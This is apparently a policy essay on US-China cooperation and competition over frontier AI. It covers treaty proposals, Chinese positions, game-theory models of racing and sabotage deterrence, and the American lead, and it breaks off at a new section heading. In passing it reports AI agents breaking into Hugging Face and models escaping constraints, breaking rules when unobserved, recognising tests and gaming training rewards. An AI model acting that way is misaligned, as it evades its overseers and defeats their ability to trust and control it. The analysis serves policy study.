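The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulation at compute thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000, partly because nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous model. That number also falls as methods improve. MIRI's draft deals with this by setting a cautious limit and letting the technical body change it within days, although a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

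An inspector can count operations, but the count is a poor measure of danger. Limits based on ability reflect the danger better but are harder to apply. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that might already cover models on sale, and companies would argue in court about what "broad" means. Two governments that distrust each other could easily disagree about whether a model meets such a definition.

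To narrow the disagreement, Wong (2026) suggested in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that a joint committee of officials and outside experts keep an updated list of warning signs, such as a model seeking power or acting against people. Agreeing on the list would not require anyone to stop anything, and a treaty could later attach consequences to it. But both governments would have to agree on what counts as a warning sign before knowing whose model would show one first.

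### Enforcement that could start a war

MIRI's draft allows a member with "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence to attack that member's data center. The attacking country would judge the evidence itself, and the council would review the attack afterward. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but it is hard to imagine either country keeping that promise after a missile strike on its territory.

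Scher and colleagues replied that force would be a last resort and that clear rules would make it less likely, because countries would know in advance what would provoke an attack. They also pointed out that governments already use force this way without a treaty, citing the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program and the Israeli and American airstrikes on it in June 2025.

Unlike Iran, China and the United States could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a strike meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage might deter a race even without an agreement, but the risk of escalation would remain. The more believable penalty for cheating is that the other country would resume training. That would deter a government only if it expected to be caught before it gained a decisive lead.

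## The Chinese case for cooperation on equal terms

Americans have written most of the detailed plans for an agreement with China. The Chinese government has called for international cooperation on AI since 2023, but it has said little about what it wants from the new dialogue with Washington. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua University, conceded in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that Beijing had published no clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

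The best evidence of what the Chinese government wants is its general statements on governing AI. Speeches by Xi and statements from the foreign ministry are official policy. Articles in Communist Party journals carry authority but are not always official policy, and scholars speak for themselves even when they advise the government. Officials and scholars mostly agree that China should help reduce AI's dangers if it has an equal part in writing the rules.

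### A preference for the United Nations

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. In it, China called on governments to test AI systems according to how risky they are and to keep AI under human control. It opposed exclusive groups of countries and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American chip controls. It also supported creating an international institution for AI within the UN framework.

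A longer Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after Trump published his own AI Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan combined safety testing and common standards with help for poorer countries that lack data centers and trained staff.

Xi announced the founding of WAICO at the same conference a year later, in a speech that China Daily published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). According to the German broadcaster DW, twelve Asian and ten African countries signed up, as did Russia, Brazil, Cuba and a few others. Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years and offered 30 countries a weather-warning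 system. He did not mention any power for WAICO to inspect frontier models.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. She wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that she would not believe WAICO was gaining traction until a broader range of countries joined.

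China still wants the UN to have the central role. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on September 28, three days after Xi's visit to the United States ended. He also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity," according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

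The UN suits China because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, so the United States and its allies cannot write the rules there alone. But the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). A deal between the two would cover nearly all of the most capable models, while a UN rule that either rejected would miss many of them. Some Chinese experts accept this, and the essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published before the May summit argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward an effective system.

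### What Xi means by human control

Xi told the Shanghai conference that governments needed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control." He also urged them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

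She cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In September, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. An American negotiator who raises loss of control might mean an escaped AI agent, while a Chinese counterpart might also think of a chatbot that spreads banned political ideas.

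Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the change in Xi's language was real but modest. She wrote for DigiChina that while Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and focused on regulating how companies used them. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Beijing has more reason to take part in international discussions of extreme risks. She left open whether that reflected conviction or opportunism.

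Concern about control has not made the government willing to slow down. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Beijing rejected the idea. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Yet in May, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reported that Chinese diplomats had floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. The two positions are compatible if China would consider a pause that all countries negotiated together but not one proposed by an American company that wants to keep chips out of China.

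### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan (Qing, 2026). The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what humans expected and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage word for word on November 27 in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

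Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the leadership's thinking, so a warning there reaches people a scientist's open letter would not. The warning also went further than Xi had in July, when he spoke of losing control but not of human survival.

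In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the journal published a commentary on its website titled *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026). Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans would lose control completely, and the view of Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, that such fears project human behavior onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered the risk real. Qing later stated the danger directly and cited no skeptics.

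The essay is still weak evidence of a change in policy. According to the LessWrong post, the essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress that need not involve AI rapidly improving itself.

Qing's remedies were also much milder than the warning. Qing blamed "certain countries" for export controls and for forming small clubs outside the UN, and said the resulting distrust held back work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing recommended starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These projects might build trust, but they would not help anyone detect or stop a model that had escaped its developer.

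In a more practical passage, Qing wrote that flaws in widely used open models had harmed companies in dozens of countries during 2026, and that conflicting national rules on reporting such flaws had delayed the response. This is a good argument for an incident channel with common reporting rules.

Zeng Yi, who joined Sanders's panel in April, has gone further than the government. He told People's Daily (2026), the Party's official newspaper, that it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush into disaster. He also wanted an international body that could enforce rules, and he doubted that training models on human feedback, the usual way of making them behave, would work on superintelligence. The newspaper printed his argument, which suggests that officials tolerate it, but the government has not adopted it.

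### What Chinese scholars propose

Xiao Qian thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and wants the two governments to work on one problem at a time. She also thinks the idea of an "AI race" gives both countries reasons to neglect safety. In her article, she divides the agenda into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider social effects.

She would start with non-state actors. The governments could identify infrastructure that deserves special protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber operations that neither side should carry out with AI. A joint technical group on malfunctions would meet regularly to compare tests and incident reports. Protecting children and helping workers who lose their jobs might be the least sensitive subjects.

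Xiao had worked on her first topic, non-state actors, before Bessent made them his priority. In March 2026, two months earlier, CISS published *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Xiao wrote one chapter, and her colleague Sun Chenghao wrote another, about terrorists who obtain powerful language models.

On incidents, she proposed starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies instead of a grand hotline. She pointed out that companies and universities have most of the expertise, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis, so an official who receives a warning also needs a quick way to reach people who understand it. Researchers also need places to meet without worrying that attending will make it harder to travel later.

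She asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington imposed new ones just before the Shenzhen meeting, though it is hard to know whether the timing did any damage.

Sun proposes bringing the 2024 nuclear statement into the UN and extending it to other nuclear powers. Britain and France made a similar pledge with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the main obstacle.

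To put the statement into practice, he wants the two countries to agree on red lines and methods for assessing risk. They might, for example, let AI sort satellite images but require officers to confirm an apparent attack with a separate sensor before they advise a president. Leaders would then depend less on a program's judgment, but each military would have to reveal something about how its warning systems work, which is probably why the original statement left the subject out. Beyond nuclear weapons, Sun suggested that the two countries assess the risks of losing control of AI agents and of terrorists misusing AI.

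Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, focuses more on the terms of cooperation than on its topics. She argued that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they share some guardrails. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarizes the three conditions she set.

Her first condition is reciprocity, meaning that both sides should share information about incidents, tests and attempts to make models misbehave. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone. Her second condition is a limited scope. She wants cooperation to cover serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but does not want "AI security" to become a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Her third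 is openness to the Global South, because she does not want a few technological powers to govern AI as a closed club.

These conditions can conflict. Two governments can keep a warning about a dangerous model secret for a few days, but a forum of 100 countries probably cannot. The two governments could handle urgent incidents privately and develop general standards in a wider group, but poorer countries would then have no say in the decisions that matter most in a crisis.

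### Chips as a test of sincerity

In his Shanghai speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials often use such language to complain about export controls, which they see as containment, a policy of keeping China behind. They find it hard to believe that a government trying to hold back China's AI industry wants only to make it safer.

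Three research assistants at Cai's center were blunter in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calling chips the most consequential and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. Their example was the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. By the May summit, Washington had reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any when the assistants wrote.

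American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and gave the US government a share of the revenue. The research assistants wrote that the testing raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that paying the share might mean accepting American authority over the supply chain. They did not think China would treat "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access to the market. This was their own analysis, not a statement of policy.

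Equal terms can mean an equal say in the rules or equal access to compute. The United States could give China an equal say in designing a safety test without selling it any chips. Equal access to compute would require the United States to give up its main means of staying ahead.

### The memory of unequal treaties

Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, explained in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* why Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. In the 19th century, Britain and other powers used military force to impose "unequal treaties" that opened Chinese ports, took territory and exempted foreigners from Chinese law. Zhao said this history made officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

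Bessent gave Chinese officials a recent reason for suspicion. In May he said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world." He also said that Washington could discuss guardrails because it was ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably interpret these remarks as a plan to write the rules while China was weak.

Zhao's argument seriously challenges McGuire's view that China will bargain only when it is behind. If Chinese strategists think that being behind is the worst time to sign an agreement, a larger American lead would make them less willing to accept limits. The history of nuclear testing gives Zhao some support. China denounced the partial test ban of 1963, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had negotiated without it, and exploded its first bomb the next year. It signed a comprehensive ban in 1996,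 after completing its own tests. But China accepted the 2024 nuclear statement while it was behind in AI, so it may mainly resist agreements that would limit its progress.

### Why open weights matter

China's attachment to open weights also affects the terms it would accept. Xi told the Shanghai conference to "encourage open source," despite speculation that Chinese companies would soon close their models for reasons of cost and safety. Schaefer thought free Chinese models gave Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology.

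Supporters also describe open weights as a matter of fairness and safety. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, wrote that the leading models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) were all free to download and could cost less than a tenth as much to use as comparable closed American models. Chinese developers also argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and run open models for defense, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). As an example, Xiao said that an open Zhipu model had helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

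That is a real benefit, but attackers can download the same models. The *Qiushi* essay itself mentioned criminals who used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content. For now, Beijing would not accept an agreement that banned open weights altogether. It would be more likely to accept a rule requiring developers to test a model for biological and hacking risks before publishing it, especially if the same tests applied to closed American models.

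### Is Beijing using safety to get something else?

Many Americans suspect that China's real aims are chips and status. The strongest evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024, where Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety unless the United States first lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the talks. American diplomats also recall that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, called Chinese statements about AI safety performative and said their purpose was "to make the Americans look bad."

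Some Chinese texts fit that description. Zhong blamed the Hugging Face break-in on America's market-led approach and low attention to safety, then presented Xi's proposals as the remedy.

The Chinese reply is that American behavior invites the same suspicion. Xiao wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared dangers while it expanded sanctions and treated Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Some people in China suspect that American companies use safety to control how the technology develops, or that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets.

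China could want chips or status and still be concerned about safety. The *Qiushi* essay appeared in Chinese in a journal for Party officials, so it was probably not written to impress Americans. Beijing also may not be willing to say whatever it must to get chips. It hesitated over buying H200s, and Trump said it had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. China may care as much about who controls the supply as about the chips themselves. If so, Washington would gain less than it expects by offering to sell a few more in return for promises on safety.

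## Does racing serve either country's interest?

People who want to keep the American lead and people who want binding limits both appeal to self-interest. The first group thinks a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, while the second thinks a race could destroy the winner too. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, helps identify the assumptions behind each view.

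### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, with payoffs chosen for illustration. A sole winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.6. After a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, each gets −1.

The chance of catastrophe is q if one side races and p if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 on average. One side's payoffs are then:

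| Situation | Working | Low danger (q = 0.05, p = 0.10) | High danger (q = 0.25, p = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It races alone | (1 − q) × 1 − q | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both race | (1 − p) × 0.5 − p | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| It holds back and the rival races | (1 − q) × 0 − q | −0.05 | −0.25 |

When the danger is low, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.90 instead of 0.60 if the rival holds back, and 0.35 instead of −0.05 if the rival races. So both sides race and get 0.35, although each would have got 0.60 if both had held back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. A study described in RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) found that the United States and China could face this dilemma.

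When the danger is high, holding back is the best reply to a rival that also holds back (0.60 against 0.50), but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (−0.10 against −0.25). This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Let x be the chance that the rival holds back:

holding back pays 0.60x − 0.25(1 − x) = 0.85x − 0.25

racing pays 0.50x − 0.10(1 − x) = 0.60x − 0.10

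The two are equal when 0.25x = 0.15, or x = 0.6. A side that is less than 60% confident in its rival will race, even though a race between them has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe.

In an assurance game, inspections can help by making each country more confident that the other is holding back. That confidence is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country still gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival won't. An agreement then also needs a penalty for cheating, such as the rival resuming the race.

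If q is 25% and p is above 50%, a country does better by holding back, even if its rival races. People who expect superintelligence to destroy whoever builds it think the world is in roughly this position.

### What winning and losing are worth

The case for racing depends as much on the payoffs as on the odds. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying in September 2026 that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." If losing is as bad as catastrophe, the loser's payoff falls from 0 to −1. At the high level of danger, the United States would then need to be about 86% confident, rather than 60%, that China would hold back before doing so itself.

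In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) approvingly quoted Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, on why second place might be worth so little. The United States could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles. But if better AI helps to build better AI, falling behind may make it "impossible for you to ever catch up."

The example also treats the two countries as equals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, objected that China knows it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. To include this in the example, suppose the United States would win 80% of the races that avoid catastrophe:

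| Both race | Payoff to the United States | Payoff to China |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| High danger | 0.08 | −0.28 |

At the low level of danger, the United States slightly prefers the race to mutual restraint, which has a payoff of 0.60, so an agreement would mostly benefit Beijing. At the high level, both countries want an agreement. China would even do slightly better by holding back while the United States raced (−0.25) than by racing too (−0.28). This fits McGuire's view that a rival far behind will want limits, but only if Beijing accepts such pessimistic estimates of the danger and its own chances.

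### How competition creates the danger

The example takes p and q as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might produce the danger. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If that team's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

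A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity." A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on the same level, up to a maximum of 1:

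safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

More teams mean less safety because a team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins. Each team wins a fifth of the time in a race between five equal teams and half the time in a race between two, so teams in the larger race have less reason to be careful.

Knowledge of rivals' progress can also make the race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions:

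| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that sees a rival close behind knows that taking slightly less care could decide who wins. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 therefore has a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

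There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low. Adding teams lowers the danger when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In their model, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster between two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. They acknowledged that secrecy about capabilities could make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

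The model partly supports Amodei's argument that a longer lead improves safety, but only if the lead is over the nearest competitor, American or Chinese. It also suggests that exchanging detailed test results could be risky, because two governments that discover how close their AI systems are might race harder. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so it does not show that inspections under an agreement would do harm.

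### The case that racing defeats itself

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to build AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the usual reasons for racing to build such systems are also reasons not to. It accepted two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

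If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could steal the results and keep pace, or attack the data centers before the project was finished. Tighter security would make theft harder but an attack more tempting. China might do neither if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Such a large advantage would probably also require a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could copy or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would leave little time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be terrible. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

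Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a "trust dilemma," another name for an assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table has the 2 and the 0 reversed.) If x is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10x for holding back and 2x + (1 − x) for racing, so a side should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. They therefore thought inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The threshold was 60% in the earlier example only because the payoffs were different, and nobody has measured the payoffs in either case.

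They also described a situation in which a rational government would race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It will therefore go ahead. An agreement would change the decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

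*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast on AI is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

This argument is most convincing against a race for total dominance. A government might instead want a smaller advantage, such as a few months of superior hacking, that its rival would not go to war to prevent. Katzke and Futerman distinguished a race to superintelligence from the more common American goal of staying ahead in technology generally. They doubted that arms control could cover all AI, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but they expected a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from other AI work.

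That expectation looks less reliable now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observed that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Many businesses use such agents for ordinary work, so a tool that helps build superintelligence may look like any other office software.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could stop a race without an agreement. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether the rival lost control of it or used it as a weapon, so a government that sees a rival approaching dominance will act to disable the project. If both governments expect this, neither has much reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),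 after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

Governments would begin with covert sabotage, such as secretly corrupting a model during training. They could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that such deterrence would slow both countries, whereas a race speeds both up. In the worked example, a credible threat of sabotage would lower the payoff from racing while the other country holds back, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

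*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggested that mutual threats of sabotage might be the default outcome. Its precedents were Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will take risks to stop a dangerous rival. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and none of the three countries could retaliate as China could.

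Sabotage can deter a race only if each side can see what the other is building and has a way to stop it, and both conditions are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues noted that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They also found it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable.

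Timing makes the threat harder to believe. Rendall and colleagues found it hard to imagine either country going to war over data centers that appeared harmless. They thought a government might take that risk once a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If they are right, the threat would be least credible early on, when a project is easiest to stop, and would become more credible as leaders had less time to think.

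A mistaken belief could also start a conflict. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo argued that the perception of a rival's lead might matter more than the lead itself. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might attack their data centers or act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their most advanced chips.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, so that the United States could ride out an attack. The idea comes from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive a first strike has less reason to launch one. But the proposal conflicts with MAIM, which works only if both countries' projects remain easy to sabotage.

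### What evidence would settle the odds

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can't calculate p or q from past cases. They can only look for evidence about the steps that might lead to catastrophe.

The value of q depends mostly on how hard advanced AI is to control. It would help to know how often models break rules when they believe nobody is watching, and whether control methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones. Rendall and colleagues noted that some AI systems already break rules knowingly to earn rewards in training. Good test results are weaker evidence than they appear, because frontier models can often recognize a test. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere show that control can fail, but not how often a failure would lead to a catastrophe.

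Expert opinion does not narrow the range much. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

Researchers could estimate how far p exceeds q by comparing how long companies test their models with and without a rival close behind. p is probably higher even if nobody cuts corners, because if two independent projects each have a 5% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%. As Triolo recalled, Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes."

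How suddenly AI improves also matters, because rapid self-improvement would increase the value of winning and leave less time to make the winner's AI safe. People who expect such a jump can therefore see a reason to race if they mainly fear a Chinese government with superintelligence, or a reason to stop if they mainly fear the superintelligence itself.

Amodei and the forecaster Eli Lifland disagree largely about how quickly researchers could make the risk, q, small. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed developers could build AI safely, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

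Lifland's plan resembles a player's strategy in an assurance game. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thought the United States should resume, but only as fast as it had to.

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other questions on which people disagree, such as how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing at all. If copying is easy, a country gains little by winning the race. Rendall and colleagues thought China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and warned against provoking it.

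A government that cannot settle these questions can still prepare for several answers. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a RAND strategy in which the United States would spend money now to preserve its options. It would build tools to track frontier AI at home and abroad, develop technology to verify possible agreements, and prepare emergency plans. This costs less than committing to a single estimate of p, but it leaves open when a president should stop a training run.

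### A contest with no finish line

Many writers doubt that building a certain model first would give a country a decisive advantage. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argued in Lawfare that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. Rivals quickly copy, distill and reverse-engineer new models, so a country that rushes ahead may speed up its competitors. Arbel and Tokson added that AI products have few network effects, the advantages a service gains as more people use it, so an early leader may not keep its customers.

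On this view, the winner's prize in the worked example is smaller. If it falls from 1 to 0.7, racing alone yields 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.615 even at the low level of danger, barely more than the 0.60 from mutual restraint. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argued that coming second in nuclear weapons could have been disastrous in World War II but mattered less in the Cold War. He thought the case for an AI race depended on whether AI would be a "super weapon" and whether the rivalry was already a struggle for survival.

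On this view, the more important contest is over adoption, or how widely a country puts AI to use. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* calls for training for a marathon instead of a sprint to AGI. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China might already be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. It adds that adoption depends on public trust, which gives a country its own reasons to make AI safe. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) similarly argues that the value of AI depends on how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

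If adoption matters most, the United States could slow the development of frontier models without slowing their use. Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the country could do this without losing its advantage over China, which came mainly from its stock of compute rather than its research lead of a few months.

But adoption can become a race too. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy assumes that the side that learns and fields AI fastest will win, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026). Two militaries that rush to field unreliable systems could cause an accident or escalation even if neither is trying to build superintelligence.

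Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argued more broadly against relying on speed. In a January 2026 paper, *A New Age of Nations*, he wrote that leading countries "will not merely have the best AI models" but will also make their societies more competitive. RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026) quotes the passage.

Mazarr explained his reasoning in a RAND (2026) podcast that June. French scientists were as inventive as British ones during the Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more private capital to invest and networks of engineers who experimented with new machines. Over the following decades, Britons also limited the damage from industrialization by reforming child labor, working conditions and politics. The Soviet Union seemed to be pulling ahead in science in the 1950s, when it launched the first satellite, but the more open and adaptable American society lasted longer.

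Mazarr drew on earlier RAND research that identified seven qualities of successful countries, including national ambition, shared opportunity and a willingness to learn and adapt. AI could strengthen or weaken each of them. For example, DeepSeek's success produced an outpouring of national pride in China, but people who let AI think for them or expect it to take their jobs may lose ambition. A country could build the best models and still become more divided and less capable. Mazarr therefore recommended teaching people about AI, improving the government's expertise and supporting uses that widen opportunity. He also thought some government testing of models before release could reassure the public, though too much might hold back innovation.

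These recommendations would be useful whether or not the United States reached an agreement with China. But the historical evidence comes from technologies that spread over decades, and Mazarr acknowledged that Americans do not have that much time to adapt to AI. France could import British machines and catch up later. If Brose is right that a lost lead in AI cannot be regained, a healthier society might not get the chance to use its advantages.

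## How large is the American lead, and can it be held?

The case for racing depends on the United States having a lead worth protecting. In 2026 the press disagreed about whether it had one. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had upset estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap might reach nine months. New models and new export rules explain part of that swing, but much of it comes from different ways of measuring the gap.

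### Counting the months

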